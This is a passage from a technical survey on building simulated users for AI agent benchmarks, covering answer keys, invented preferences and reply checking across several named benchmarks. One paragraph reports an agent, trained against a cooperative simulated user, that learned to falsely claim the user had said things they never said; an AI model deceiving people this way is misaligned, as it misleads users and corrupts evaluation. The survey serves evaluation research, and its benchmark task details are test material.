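A made-up case shows how these replies affect the score. A customer wants a one-way economy ticket from Denver to Seattle on a Friday. Two direct flights have seats at $210, one at 8 a.m. and one at 7 p.m. The profile doesn't mention a time of day, and the answer key lists the 8 a.m. flight because the task's author happened to have that one in mind. The agent finds both and asks, "Morning or evening?"

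| The simulated user's reply | What the agent can do next | Score under the one-flight key | What would make the episode fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evening, please" (plain invention) | Book the evening flight | 0 | Put the choice in the profile and the key, or make the key follow the reply |
| "I don't know" | Ask again, suggest a flight or pick one | Depends on the pick | Accept both flights and use a clearer reply |
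| "No preference" or "don't care" | Pick either | Depends on the pick | Accept both flights |
| "No preference, use your judgement" | Pick either, if its policy allows | Depends on the pick | Accept both flights |
| "Evening, but morning works too" | Book either, most likely the evening | Usually 0 | Accept both flights |
| "Morning, I'm an early riser" (guess from the persona) | Book the morning flight | 1, by luck | Put the choice in the profile |
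| "Irrelevant" | Guess | Depends on the guess | Accept both flights and don't penalise the question |
| Out-of-scope marker | Nothing, since the run is over | 0 | Leave the run out of the average and repair the task |

An answer key that accepts only one flight is unfair whichever of these replies the user gives. Even the early-riser reply gets the agent its point only because the model's guess happened to match that of the task's author. An agent that is told "no preference" and picks at random will average 0.5, with a pass^4 of about 0.06, even though every booking gave the customer what she wanted.

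An agent that doesn't ask may do better. If it proposes the first flight in the search results, which is probably the earlier one, and the simulated user agrees, it scores 1 every time, so the key rewards skipping a reasonable question. The scoring gap is widest under the out-of-scope policy, where an agent that asks always gets 0 if the scorer treats the run like any other.

The user's exact wording also matters. The τ²-bench shop policy forbids the agent to give subjective recommendations. Under a similar airline policy, a user who said "whatever you think is best" would be asking for a recommendation the agent isn't allowed to give, and a strict agent might refuse and repeat its question. The user can avoid this by saying "Either is fine, just book one of them," which doesn't require an opinion.

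To match the reply, the scorer needs a set of acceptable databases in place of a single one:

$$r_{\text{action}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_{\text{final}} \in \mathcal{D}(p, u) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$D_{\text{final}}$ is the database at the end of the run, and $\mathcal{D}(p, u)$ is the set of databases consistent with the profile *p*, the business's rules and what the user said, *u*. If the user says "no preference", the set contains both the morning and the evening bookings. If the user says "Evening, please", it contains only the evening one, so an agent that books the morning flight rightly fails.

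If the key depends on *u*, a program or a judge model has to extract the user's choice from the conversation, and it can make mistakes. A key that depends only on the profile is simpler and works for every reply that leaves the choice open. It can list the acceptable databases, but the list grows quickly, and two flights, three payment methods and two seats already give twelve. The author can instead require exact matches for the fixed arguments and check only that the open ones are allowed, so any flight on the right route and date at the right price would pass.

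Accepting both flights makes the task easier, since an agent that ignores the time of day still gets full marks. If the task is meant to test whether the agent asks, the profile needs a definite preference that the user states only when asked, such as "if asked, you want the evening flight". To vary the correct answer between runs, the task author can draw the preference at random before each run and generate both the profile and the answer key from that draw. The user can then answer decisively without the simulator having to make up a preference.

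### Saying yes to the agent's suggestion

Now suppose the agent doesn't ask about the time. It writes, "I can book you on the 7 p.m. flight for $210. Shall I go ahead?" and the simulated user says yes. The agent scores 0, but it would have scored 1 if it had offered the 8 a.m. flight. A reviewer who searches the user's lines for invented preferences won't find any, because the user only accepted the agent's offer.

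If the benchmark has a standing rule that users have no preference where their profile is silent, agreeing to either flight is correct and the answer key is at fault. Without such a rule, saying yes invents a preference. A more informative reply would be "Yes, and either time is fine", which gives the yes that the policy requires and makes clear in the transcript that the agent chose the time.

Agents have good reason to propose an option instead of asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its next action and asks only if that outweighs the burden of the question. When users can easily correct the assistant after it acts, it estimates that asking first often brings no benefit. An airline agent that proposes a flight and waits for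 confirmation is in much the same position, because the customer can still object. The strategy relies on users objecting to wrong proposals, so a simulated user that agrees to everything makes it look worse than it is.

Simulated users sometimes agree too readily. Bose and colleagues describe an agent, trained by trial and error against a cooperative simulated user, that learned to claim the user had said things they never said. In the conversation they print, all five of the agent's questions begin with such a claim, for example that the user had mentioned a preference for auditory repetition. The simulated user, a violin maker, never objects. Four of his replies are noncommittal, and in the fifth he volunteers that he has "a basic understanding of diagnostic processes". Bose and colleagues call the pattern systematic but don't give a rate. They ran their main experiments with a passive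 user that answers minimally, which seems sensible, though such a user could let a false claim pass just as easily.

*CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring it. Its simulated shoppers have detailed preferences and dealbreakers, and they talk to a sales agent that recommends products from a catalogue of 468. A decision counts as correct if the shopper buys an acceptable product from among those recommended, or buys nothing when none is acceptable. GPT-5.6 made the correct decision in 73.1% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72.3%. The paper reports that shoppers were too lenient and that the agent's tone swayed them, sometimes into buying unsuitable products and sometimes into rejecting good ones. The incorrect decisions, about 27% of conversations, therefore include both kinds of error. These shoppers had stated preferences, so the experiment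 doesn't test what happens when the profile is silent, but a model that can be swayed against stated preferences will probably be swayed then too.

Some evidence suggests that simulated users are no more suggestible than people. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compares the two in interactive visual worlds where an AI partner makes suggestions. People with high trust in AI accepted 32.3% of the suggestions, and those with low trust accepted 24.3%. For simulated users with matching profiles, the figures were 32.9% and 20.1%. However, playing a game with a partner is very different from confirming a refund, and the human data are limited. The accompanying speech analysis covers only 154 human utterances, compared with 63,512 simulated ones.

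None of these figures measures how often a simulated user says yes to a detail that its profile leaves open or contradicts, which is the rate a benchmark author would most like to have. The author can estimate it by stopping a conversation just before the agent asks for consent and giving the simulated user several versions of the request. Some versions should change a detail that the profile fixes, such as the date, and others a detail that it leaves open, such as the time of day. A faithful user rejects a wrong date and accepts any time of day. If the user also accepts a wrong date, its yes in the rest of the benchmark is very weak evidence that a request matches the profile.

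Relying on a general quality score to catch this would be risky. When Zhou and colleagues instructed simulated users to approve broken work, some existing composite scores were higher for those users than for the normal ones.

### Matching the reply to the question

For customer-service tasks, "either is fine" is the best default for preferences, provided the answer key accepts either. It keeps the conversation going, sounds like something a customer would say and doesn't penalize the agent for asking. "I don't know" is better reserved for questions about facts. "Irrelevant" suits only a narrow test of whether the agent finds a particular question, and even there "please proceed with your best judgment" gives the agent the same freedom while keeping the user in character. When the score depends on the answer, there is little reason to have the simulated user guess from the persona, since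 a task author who likes the guess can write it into the profile.

The out-of-scope marker is still useful during trial runs, where each occurrence points to a task that may need another line in the profile. Once the benchmark is in use, the marker should be a last resort, because it ends the run before the agent can finish the task.

| The agent asks for | What the simulated user should do | What the scorer should do |
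|---|---|---|
| A fact the user might plausibly not know, such as an order number | Say it doesn't have it and offer an identifying detail from the profile | Stay as it is, once the author has checked that a correct agent has another route |
| A fact anyone would know, such as their date of birth | Give it from the profile, where the author has copied it from the record | Stay as it is |
| A preference that cannot affect the score | Say that either is fine | Stay as it is |
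| A preference that can affect the score, where any permitted choice would satisfy the user | Say that either is fine and ask the agent to pick one | Accept every permitted outcome |
| A preference that the task is meant to make the agent discover | Give it when asked, from a conditional line in the profile | Accept only the matching outcome |
| Consent to an action whose details all match the profile | Say yes | Stay as it is |
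| Consent to an action that includes an open detail | Say yes and add that the detail doesn't matter | Accept every permitted value of that detail |
| Consent to an extra that the profile doesn't mention | Decline | Accept only outcomes without the extra |
| Consent to something the profile rules out | Refuse, with the reason from the profile | Stay as it is |
| Something that no reply can answer without breaking the profile or the rules | End the run as out of scope | Leave the run out of the average and flag the task for repair |

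## Limiting replies to fixed answers or to the state of the environment

A rule such as "say that either is fine" works only if the model playing the user detects that its profile doesn't answer the agent's question and then follows the rule. With a single prompt, the model has to do both while staying in character. Some benchmarks split this work into steps or use ordinary code for part of it, which gives the model fewer chances to make something up.

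### Classifying the question before answering it

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that turn a vague request into an SQL database query. In one task, the user wants a ranking of the artifacts that "need urgent care". The agent has to ask what makes care urgent, and learns that the ranking uses an Artifact Vulnerability Score. The documentation doesn't define that score, so the agent has to ask for the formula too. Annotators planted both gaps and linked each one to the part of the correct query that fills it.

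Whenever the agent asks something, a first model call reads the question and picks one of three actions:

- AMB, if the question is about a gap that the annotators planted.
- LOC, if the question is reasonable but the annotators didn't mark the point, for example a question about formatting. The model also picks the part of the correct query that contains the answer. A program has already split the query into its components, so "how many" can lead to the counting function even though the two share no words.
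- UNA, if the question is out of bounds and the user should decline to answer.

A second call then words the reply that goes with the chosen action. The two calls see different things:

| Information | First call (picks the action) | Second call (words the reply) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's question | Yes | Yes |
| The planted gaps | Yes | Yes |
| The correct query, in parts | Yes | Yes |
| The correct query as a whole | No | Yes |
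| The original, unambiguous request | No | Yes |
| The database's tables and columns | No | Yes |
| The chosen action | Not yet made | Yes |
| The earlier conversation | No | No |

To test this design, Huo and colleagues built UserSim-Guard, a set of 2,100 questions that an agent might put to the simulated user. Seven annotators wrote questions for each action. For AMB, they asked about the planted gaps. For LOC, they asked about other points in the correct query that might confuse an agent. For UNA, they asked for things the user must not give away, namely the correct query, the layout of the database or step-by-step guidance. They phrased the questions in terse, normal and wordy styles. A second annotator checked each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

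The comparison is with a simulated user that runs on one plain prompt, which also contains the planted gaps and the correct query. This table shows the percentage of replies that failed, according to a judge model:

| Model playing the user | Design | AMB | LOC | UNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Plain prompt | 10.4% | 10.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Two calls | 5.1% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
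| GPT-4o | Plain prompt | 12.3% | 10.6% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | Two calls | 5.4% | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain prompt | 7.7% | 8.0% | 67.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two calls | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

The gain is largest on the unanswerable questions and holds for all three models. On the other questions, the plain prompt already worked about nine times out of ten. The paper's headline figures, 67.4% and 2.7%, come from different models.

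The plain prompt told the model to decline any question that wasn't about a planted gap, and threatened to have it fired if it disobeyed. Read literally, this rule also forbids answering LOC questions, yet the model handled roughly 90% of those acceptably. It seems to have ignored the rule whenever it could see an answer in the correct query, which helped with reasonable questions but also led it to answer forbidden ones. Adding a separate decision step with an explicit option to refuse worked much better than the warning, although the two designs also differ in what they allow the simulated user to answer.

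These numbers are only indirect evidence about invented preferences. A failure on a UNA question is usually a leak, where the user gives the agent true information that the agent shouldn't have. None of the three kinds of UNA question resembles "morning or evening?". The judge model's prompt also contains only the question and the reply, not the correct query. That is enough to detect a leak but not to distinguish a true answer from a plausible invention, so the error rates of around 5% on AMB and LOC questions may be too low.

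BIRD-INTERACT also limits invention by using the correct query as an unusually complete profile. If the agent asks how many rows to return, the answer is in the query. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have only a vague goal and no finished answer in mind, but they accept this difference for the sake of reliable scoring.

A customer-service benchmark could copy the idea by giving the second call the answer key. The simulated user would then name whichever flight the key lists, which is fair to an agent that asks. However, the user would also know the whole solution and might reveal it. It would be safer to keep the key hidden and add a fourth action for open preferences, with "either is fine" as its reply. UNA doesn't cover this case well, because the agent is stuck if the customer says that a question about flight times is out of scope.

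### Letting the environment answer

In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues gave the simulated user a mock phone, a small program with settings such as airplane mode. The user has 15 functions for reading the phone's state and 15 for changing it. In one task, the user is John Smith, whose phone shows "No Service". Before the conversation starts, setup code turns on airplane mode and unseats the SIM card. His profile mentions the symptom but neither fault, and specifies that he will consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

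The agent finds the user's account, then asks whether airplane mode is on and whether the user sees any signal bars. The model simulating the user calls a function that reads the network status. The result lists airplane mode as on, the signal as "none" and the SIM card as invalid. The simulated user reports the first two and leaves out the SIM card, which the agent hasn't asked about.

Next, the agent asks him to turn airplane mode off. The model calls a function that changes this setting on the phone, but the status bar still shows no signal, and he tells the agent so. When the agent asks about the SIM card, another call shows that the phone doesn't recognise it. The agent suggests taking the card out and putting it back in. The model calls the function for this, the status bar changes to a full 5G signal, and he thanks the agent and ends the conversation. The scoring code for this task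 checks that the phone's service is connected.

The model never had to generate a description of what a faulty phone would display. The profile omits both faults, so the simulated user also couldn't reveal them before checking the phone.

The simulator can still fail to call a function or misreport its result, so Sierra goes too far when it claims in its announcement of τ²-bench that the simulator won't invent device settings or contradict the network status. In Jain and Sandhu's example, the simulator had such a phone but still falsely claimed to be turning off airplane mode. A program can detect a false statement like this by comparing it with the phone's state. False statements seem to be uncommon in practice, since annotators found fewer simulator errors in telecom than in the shop or the airline, and none of the telecom errors were invented details.

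The phone does much less to keep a simulated user's preferences faithful to the profile. In the task where John Smith will accept extra data but not a new plan, only his profile specifies that preference, because no function on the phone returns it. Telecom's low error rate may therefore be partly due to the tasks themselves, since a user who wants a working phone makes few choices during the repair.

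In the SIM-card conversation, the profile instructs John Smith to express mild frustration after the first fix fails, but when turning off airplane mode doesn't help, he just asks what to try next. His statements about the phone are all correct, but the model playing him missed an instruction that existed only as text. This did no harm here, but the model could have missed a preference in the same field just as easily.

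Barres and colleagues had not tried adding user tools to the shop and airline tasks. Tools could easily supply some facts. For example, a shop customer could have a function that opens a confirmation email, and could then read out a real order number instead of making one up. Tools couldn't supply the customer's choice of where a refund should go unless the developer also stored that choice as data.

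### Storing the answers in advance

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) does store such choices. Its tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps including Amazon, Spotify and Venmo. An agent could complete the original tasks without consulting anyone. *AppWorld-UL* changes them by removing a detail, making part of the request impossible or adding a condition that requires the user's approval. The information that the agent now has to ask for goes into the user's knowledge set, a list of questions with their answers.

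In one of the 516 tasks, the user wants to email a workout note to a friend called Chad, but there are two, one about a workout plan and one about motivation. The knowledge set includes the question of which note to attach, with the answer that it is the one about motivation. The simulator's prompt gives an example in which the user has asked for two white T-shirts in extra large, but the shop has only one. The stored answer is a ranking of red, black and navy blue as alternatives, with an instruction for the agent to pick the best available.

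A knowledge set can include a scripted mistake, which lets the simulated user err as a person might without improvising. One user asks to return everything from their last 32 orders, then corrects the number to 4 when the agent points out that there aren't that many orders.

The simulator sees the task instruction, the conversation so far and two lists of question-and-answer pairs. The "allowed" list contains what the user may tell the agent. The "prohibited" list contains questions the agent shouldn't ask, each with a set reply. For instance, if the agent asks a user who is buying a coffee maker for needless approval, the user replies that it doesn't have to ask.

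Before replying, the model writes out which pair the question matches, in reasoning that the agent doesn't see. Chen and colleagues found that this step improved reliability. If a pair matches, the model gives the stored answer in its own words. If none does, it gives a fixed reply telling the agent to find or decide the matter itself, ask a different question or give more details.

The fallback is meant to cover two situations. "Decide it yourself" is the right reply when the user has no view, and "give me more details" when the agent has asked a valid question badly. An agent that receives both can't tell whether it is free to choose.

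Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 replies by hand to check whether a person with the same knowledge would have replied similarly. They found 4 wrong replies, or 1.3%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3%. The sample covered only tasks with one type of interaction, where the knowledge set usually holds one or two questions. Matching is probably harder in the excluded tasks, which combine several types and average 2.5 questions.

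The 1.3% error rate is also per reply, so it isn't comparable with τ²-bench's error rates, which are per conversation. If the user spoke ten times in each conversation, about one conversation in eight would contain an error at that rate.

To test how much the choice of simulator matters, Chen and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had three models play the user in turn. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent passed every test and asked all the required questions.

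| Model playing the user | Agent's score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.8% |

They describe the variation as minimal, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. But the highest and lowest scores are 5.3 points apart, or about 27 tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the user, an agent using the open model GLM 5.1 scored 38.9%, only 2.9 points below the GPT-5.5 agent. Changing the simulator can therefore move a score by more than the gap between two neighbouring agents. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, since the comparison gives one score per simulator. All three simulators come from OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't show how another company's model would behave.

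The score also depends on the matches that the simulator reports, because the scoring program uses them to check whether the agent asked the required questions. If the simulator gives the right answer but names the wrong pair, the agent can fail despite having asked properly. Extra questions carry no penalty, because Chen and colleagues accept that an agent may have good reasons to ask things they didn't foresee.

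### Removing free wording altogether

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) restricts replies further in coding and database tasks. A model compares the agent's question with a list of known gaps, and the agent receives either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". Because the model only matches questions to gaps, it can't add a preference of its own.

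*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests search agents with a simulated user that can reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The simulated user bases its replies on a hidden description of the thing the agent is looking for. Deng and colleagues chose this format so that the agent has to form a specific guess and can't ask for all the missing information.

A short list of replies doesn't prevent a simulated user from making things up, because it can still answer "yes" when the hidden text doesn't support that answer. Such a list also handles conditional preferences badly. Suppose the agent with the T-shirt order asks, "Would black be OK?" and the user would accept black only if red is unavailable. A bare "yes" could lead the agent to buy black shirts while red ones are in stock. AppWorld-UL's stored answer avoids this by giving the whole ranking.

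*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) gives its simulated user no access to the user's preferences. The simulated user reads its requests from a predefined list. In some tasks it can give more information when the agent asks, but those replies are also scripted. This prevents it from leaking preferences that the agent is supposed to infer. The method wouldn't suit a test of whether the agent asks about preferences, unless every answer were scripted.

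### What the restrictions cost

The most obvious drawback is the preparation required. Chen and colleagues needed about six hours to design, build and check each change to a task. Huo and colleagues trained 33 candidates for a week and kept 12 as annotators, who then had to link every planted gap to a part of the correct query. In HiL-Bench, every task goes through five or six rounds of human review.

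The mock phone takes a lot of programming at the start, but Barres and colleagues could then automatically combine 15 groups of small faults into 2,285 tasks.

Some of this effort is unnecessary for an existing customer-service benchmark, because an audit of the tool-call arguments already lists the choices that affect the database. Each open argument can be stored as a question with either a definite answer or "either is fine". This doesn't cover gaps that the audit overlooked, so the simulator still needs a sensible fallback for questions that have no stored answer.

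Restricted replies such as "out of scope" can also sound stilted, though the effect on scores could be small. Huo and colleagues had human experts play the user for seven agents on 100 tasks, then compared the agents' success rates with those under simulated users. With GPT-4o as the simulated user, the correlation between the two sets of success rates was 0.84 for the two-call design and 0.61 for the plain prompt. Seven agents are too few to show that the two-call design is better on this measure, but there is no sign that it made the results less realistic.

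Misclassified questions harm the agent more directly. The boundary between the classes is sometimes unclear even to the people who define them. UserSim-Guard's annotators could treat a question about which column to choose as reasonable, but the judge model's instructions list "Which column" as an example of a question that the user should usually refuse.

Wrong refusals are a bigger problem when the agent needs several answers. HiL-Bench tasks contain 3.8 gaps on average, and an agent can't pass without filling them all. If the matching model refused one valid question in twenty, nearly a fifth of tasks with four gaps would include at least one wrong refusal. The agent could rephrase the question, but the refused attempt would still lower its score for asking relevant questions.

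All of these designs have difficulty with questions that the profile only partly answers. Suppose the profile specifies an economy seat but no time of day, and the agent asks, "Shall I look for an evening flight in economy?" If the classifier treats the question as answerable, the simulated user may say yes and invent a preference for the evening. If it treats the question as unanswerable, the user withholds the preference for economy.

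Limiting the agent to one question per turn, as BIRD-INTERACT does, doesn't solve this, because a single question can ask about two details. AppWorld-UL allows a question to match several stored pairs, which helps only if a stored pair exists for each detail. Longer replies are also risky, since Chen and colleagues saw agents ask several questions at once and then apply an answer to the wrong question.

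A better approach is to have the first call split the agent's message into separate details and choose an action for each. The second call can then combine the results into one reply, such as "Economy, yes, and any time of day is fine."

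## Tracking the user's goals and checking each reply before it is sent

Stored answers and mock phones help only where somebody has prepared them. In many customer-service benchmarks, one model still writes the user's replies freely. It must track what the user wants, what it has already said and what it must hold back, using only a single prompt and a growing transcript. One remedy is to keep a running record of the user's goals and show it to the model before each reply. Another is to use a second model call to check each reply before the agent sees it.

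### How a free-text simulator drifts

In *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025) read about 50 conversations in which two small models played users from τ-bench and from MultiWOZ, an older set of tourist-booking tasks. They sorted the simulators' failures into five types.

| Failure | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | The user should return one item and exchange another, but asks to return both. |
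| Contradiction | 23% | The profile specifies that the user doesn't have their card details, but the user makes some up. |
| Wrongful termination | 21% | The user leaves before the agent has answered, or never leaves. |
| Poor length management | 12% | The conversation reaches its length limit before the user has raised everything. |
| Misprioritization | 11% | The user gets stuck on one impossible request, or leaves after completing only one of several. |

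Most of these are failures of memory or planning. The model gets no record of its progress, so at every turn it must work out again which requests the agent has dealt with. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so the shares probably don't apply to current simulators. The list also has no category for a user who adds a wish that doesn't contradict the profile.

### Giving each part of the profile a status

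Mehri and colleagues call their remedy User Goal State Tracking. A model first splits the profile into parts of five types, and each part gets a status. Mei Davis's profile might be split like this:

| Type | Example | Status at the start | When the status changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile | She is in debt. | Aligned | Becomes misaligned, permanently, if she contradicts it or clearly fails to show it |
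| User policy | She is very brief. | Aligned | Becomes misaligned, permanently, if she breaks it |
| Task objective | Exchange the office chair. | Incomplete | Becomes attempted, then complete |
| Requirement | The new chair must be the cheapest version. | Incomplete | Becomes attempted, then complete |
| Preference | If she can have only one request, she wants the bigger saving. | Misaligned | Becomes aligned once she expresses it |

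"Attempted" means the user did enough but the agent or the system prevented success, so the simulator isn't blamed for the agent's failures.

After each round of conversation, a judge model reads the transcript and updates the status of each part in a separate call. The simulator's instructions for its next reply then include the whole list with the current statuses. If the chair exchange is still marked incomplete, that status reminds the simulator not to say goodbye yet.

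This helps with forgotten goals but does little about invented details. If Mei Davis says "Gift card, please", no status changes, because no part of her profile covers refund methods. The judge's instructions for user-profile parts also favour "aligned" unless there is a clear contradiction or an obvious missed opportunity. A benchmark author could add a user-policy part such as "states no preference that the profile doesn't give", which would at least make the judge look for invented preferences.

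The list also marks each preference as misaligned until the user expresses it, which pushes the simulator to mention them all. Mei Davis's wish for the bigger saving matters only if the agent says she can't have both requests, but if the list marks it "misaligned", the simulator might bring it up in its first message. "Not yet relevant" would be a better starting status for conditional preferences.

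### Training a simulator on the same signal

Updating the list at every turn takes a lot of computation, so Mehri and colleagues also trained two small models to track the user's goals without it. They first had Llama 3.3 70B play the user in 1,000 conversations with access to the list. Before each reply, it wrote out its reasoning about what it had achieved, what remained and how to stay in character. They then trained the small models to reproduce both the reasoning and the replies.

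The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several replies at the same point in a conversation and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward for a reply $u$ is

$$R(u) = 0.5 \times \sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathbb{I}_j(u)$$

where $\mathbb{I}_j(u)$ is 1 if the reply satisfies condition $j$ and 0 otherwise. The five conditions correspond to the five types of part, so a reply can earn up to 2.5. Nothing in the formula subtracts points for an unsupported wish, unless it also breaks one of the five conditions.

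In the test, the simulators talked to an agent running on GPT-4o mini for up to 10 exchanges per task. The test used 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 150 harder MultiWOZ tasks. The score is the percentage of parts with a successful final status, averaged over the five types.

| Simulator and domain | Plain prompt | With the status list | After learning from examples | After reinforcement learning |
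|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, airline | 82.7 | 84.1 | 89.7 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, airline | 81.8 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 91.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, retail | 82.0 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 83.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retail | 82.8 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiWOZ | 61.3 | 63.7 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiWOZ | 72.9 | 71.6 | 73.7 | 80.0 |

The paper's headline gain of 14.1 points comes from Qwen on MultiWOZ. In retail, the gains were only 1.2 and 2.9 points, even though half of the training conversations used retail tasks. The airline gains are more encouraging because the training data included no airline tasks.

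Training also led to a trade-off that is not visible in the averages. On MultiWOZ, it raised Llama's score for expressing preferences from 80.9 to 97.8 but lowered its score for staying true to the user's background from 73.6 to 59.0. User policies, which would include a rule against inventing preferences, were the weakest type almost everywhere. In retail, the trained models followed only 38% and 47% of them. The judge was also least reliable on user policies, where its statuses matched those of human annotators 72.7% of the time, compared with 85.7% overall.

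### Does the status list earn its cost?

A simpler method is to repeat the original profile before every reply, without any statuses. Mehri and colleagues compared this reminder with the status list using five models in the three domains. The status list did better in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but the reminder did much better in two of the others, and the two methods' averages over all 15 are nearly equal. The reminder is worth trying first in a free-text simulator because it needs no judge and no extra calls.

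Zheng and colleagues later ran the list method with six newer models on τ³-bench and MultiWOZ, and it scored below the plain simulator in 14 of 18 cases. They argue that having a model rewrite the state as free text can lead to formatting errors, gradual changes of meaning and confusion about what has already happened. They were testing a rival to their own design, on a fidelity score they devised, but their results and those for the reminder both suggest that the list is less useful than the original averages imply.

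Their alternative, ARGUS, stores the goals in a stack, a list in which the model works on the top item first. At each turn, a first model call can only add an item, remove the top one, modify one, or wait. A second call then writes the reply. In Mei Davis's case, the return and the exchange would start on the stack. When the agent asks for her postcode, the first call adds "give postcode" on top and removes it once she has answered. When the agent explains the one-request limit, the call modifies the pending goals to follow her instruction about the bigger saving. The original goals stay on the stack throughout, so they aren't lost when the agent asks a side question.

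ARGUS beat the plain simulator in 15 of the 18 cases. With the largest Qwen model in retail, the fidelity score rose from 73.1 to 91.3. The gains nearly disappeared on MultiWOZ, where scores ranged from 2.1 points below the plain simulator's to 3.1 points above. If the agent asks where to send a refund and the profile doesn't include this, the first call can add "say where the refund should go" to the stack, but the stack still won't contain the answer.

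Zheng and colleagues also trained small simulators and rewarded individual steps instead of the agent's final success. A simulator rewarded for success can learn to reveal everything early or make up helpful details. In their airline results, ARGUS raised the largest model's fidelity score from 75.1 to 87.0, while the agent's success rate fell from 47.2% to 42.4%.

A simulator can also follow an explicit instruction for what each turn should do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, trained one on six such instructions, including "supply" for providing information or a choice and "repair" for correcting the agent. It performed the requested kind of turn 86.6% of the time. A "repair" instruction could stop a simulated user from accepting a flight on the wrong date. But if the agent asks a question the profile doesn't answer and the instruction is "supply", the simulator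 must give an answer that has no basis in the profile.

### A state that changes during the conversation

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, also update a state at every turn, but theirs describes the user's mood, mental effort and current intent. It is mainly a tool for human realism. In the version designed for targeted tests, the evaluator sets a starting state $z_0$ and a profile $c$ of how the user reacts, for example how quickly they lose patience. At each turn $t$, the simulator first updates the state and then writes the reply $u_t$:

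$$z_t \sim P(z_t \mid h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, c), \qquad u_t \sim P(u_t \mid h_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far. Both steps use only this history, whereas the data used to train simulators often includes information from later in the conversation. A common way to train a simulator is to label finished conversations, for example "the user ends up frustrated", and teach a model to produce the user's lines from the label. But the original agent may have caused the frustration. Because the label describes how the conversation ended, the trained simulator then acts angry even with a good agent.

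Tennenholtz and colleagues tested both designs with four shopping agents, running 500 conversations for each. With the label "ends frustrated", users became frustrated in 75% to 78% of conversations, whichever agent they talked to. With a low-patience profile, the rate was 38.6% for a dry, wordy agent and 9.8% for an empathetic one. The empathetic agent's advantage with impatient users was visible only with the low-patience profile.

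The same mistake could put a false preference in a profile. Suppose a real customer accepts a gift-card refund only because the agent suggested it, and an annotator reading the log writes "wants the refund on a gift card". A simulator using that profile will demand a gift card from every new agent. Profiles based on real conversations should therefore include only what the customer wanted before the agent influenced them.

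If the model could rewrite the user's intent at each turn, it might add a new goal to the state and then follow it faithfully. The design of Mehri and colleagues avoids this problem because the goals are set before the conversation and their statuses depend only on past turns. For a benchmark with a fixed answer key, it makes sense to let the user's mood change but keep the goals fixed.

### Rejecting a reply before the agent sees it

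A goal tracker can only influence the next reply, but a reply checker can block a bad one. In the shopping and travel benchmark *AcCoRD*, a second model call checks each candidate reply against the simulator's full instructions and the conversation history. If the reply is inconsistent with the scenario, the simulator gets an explanation and tries again, for up to five attempts.

The checker needs the full instructions partly because of what *AcCoRD* calls triggered preferences, which the user forms only when the agent mentions something relevant. A runner might not know that shoes with carbon-fibre plates exist until the agent mentions a pair, and then want them. In a transcript, this preference looks just like an invented one, but it is in the scenario, marked "only reveal if mentioned".

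GPT-5.1, which plays the user, is much better at withholding these preferences than at revealing them at the right moment. In the unit tests, where a judge model grades individual replies, it correctly withheld a preference 99.7% of the time in shopping and 95.7% in travel. When the agent named the relevant feature, it revealed the preference only 78.2% of the time in shopping and 75.0% in travel. An agent can therefore name the right feature and still not learn the user's preference.

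Of the travel replies, 83.0% passed every one of the eight unit tests that applied to them. There is no comparison with the checker switched off, so its effect is unknown. The tests also miss made-up answers to questions the user's instructions don't cover. The test on preference values, for example, applies only if the instructions specify a value, so an invented answer to "morning or evening?" would count as "not applicable".

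*From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay et al., 2025) uses a more elaborate loop. Its benchmark, EHR-ChatQA, has 366 tasks in which a user with no database skills asks an agent about hospital records. In one task, the user wants to know how many patients admitted in the last 90 days have a family history of breast cancer. The simulated user starts with a vague request and adds the conditions gradually.

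A verifier checks each of the simulated user's replies before it is sent. If it rejects one, another model call, the reviser, explains the problem and writes a new version, which goes back to the verifier. Each further revision starts from the previous one. After the conversation, a separate validator checks the whole transcript. If it finds an error by the simulated user, the run starts again with that error added to the verifier's and reviser's instructions.

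The errors that forced re-runs had got past the verifier:

| Error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Omitting a condition, such as the 90-day limit | 41.8% |
| Ending the conversation too early | 19.5% |
| Deviating from the instruction | 15.6% |
| Breaking the style rules, for example by revealing every goal at once | 15.4% |
| Other, such as leaking knowledge or confirming a wrong value | 7.7% |

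Omissions and early endings make up 61.3% of the total. A reply-by-reply check misses them, likely because each reply can be fine on its own. Leaving out the 90-day limit, for example, becomes an error only when the user says goodbye. A checker should therefore also test whether any goal or condition is still open at the final message. A goal tracker would work well for this, and its list needs updating only when the user tries to leave.

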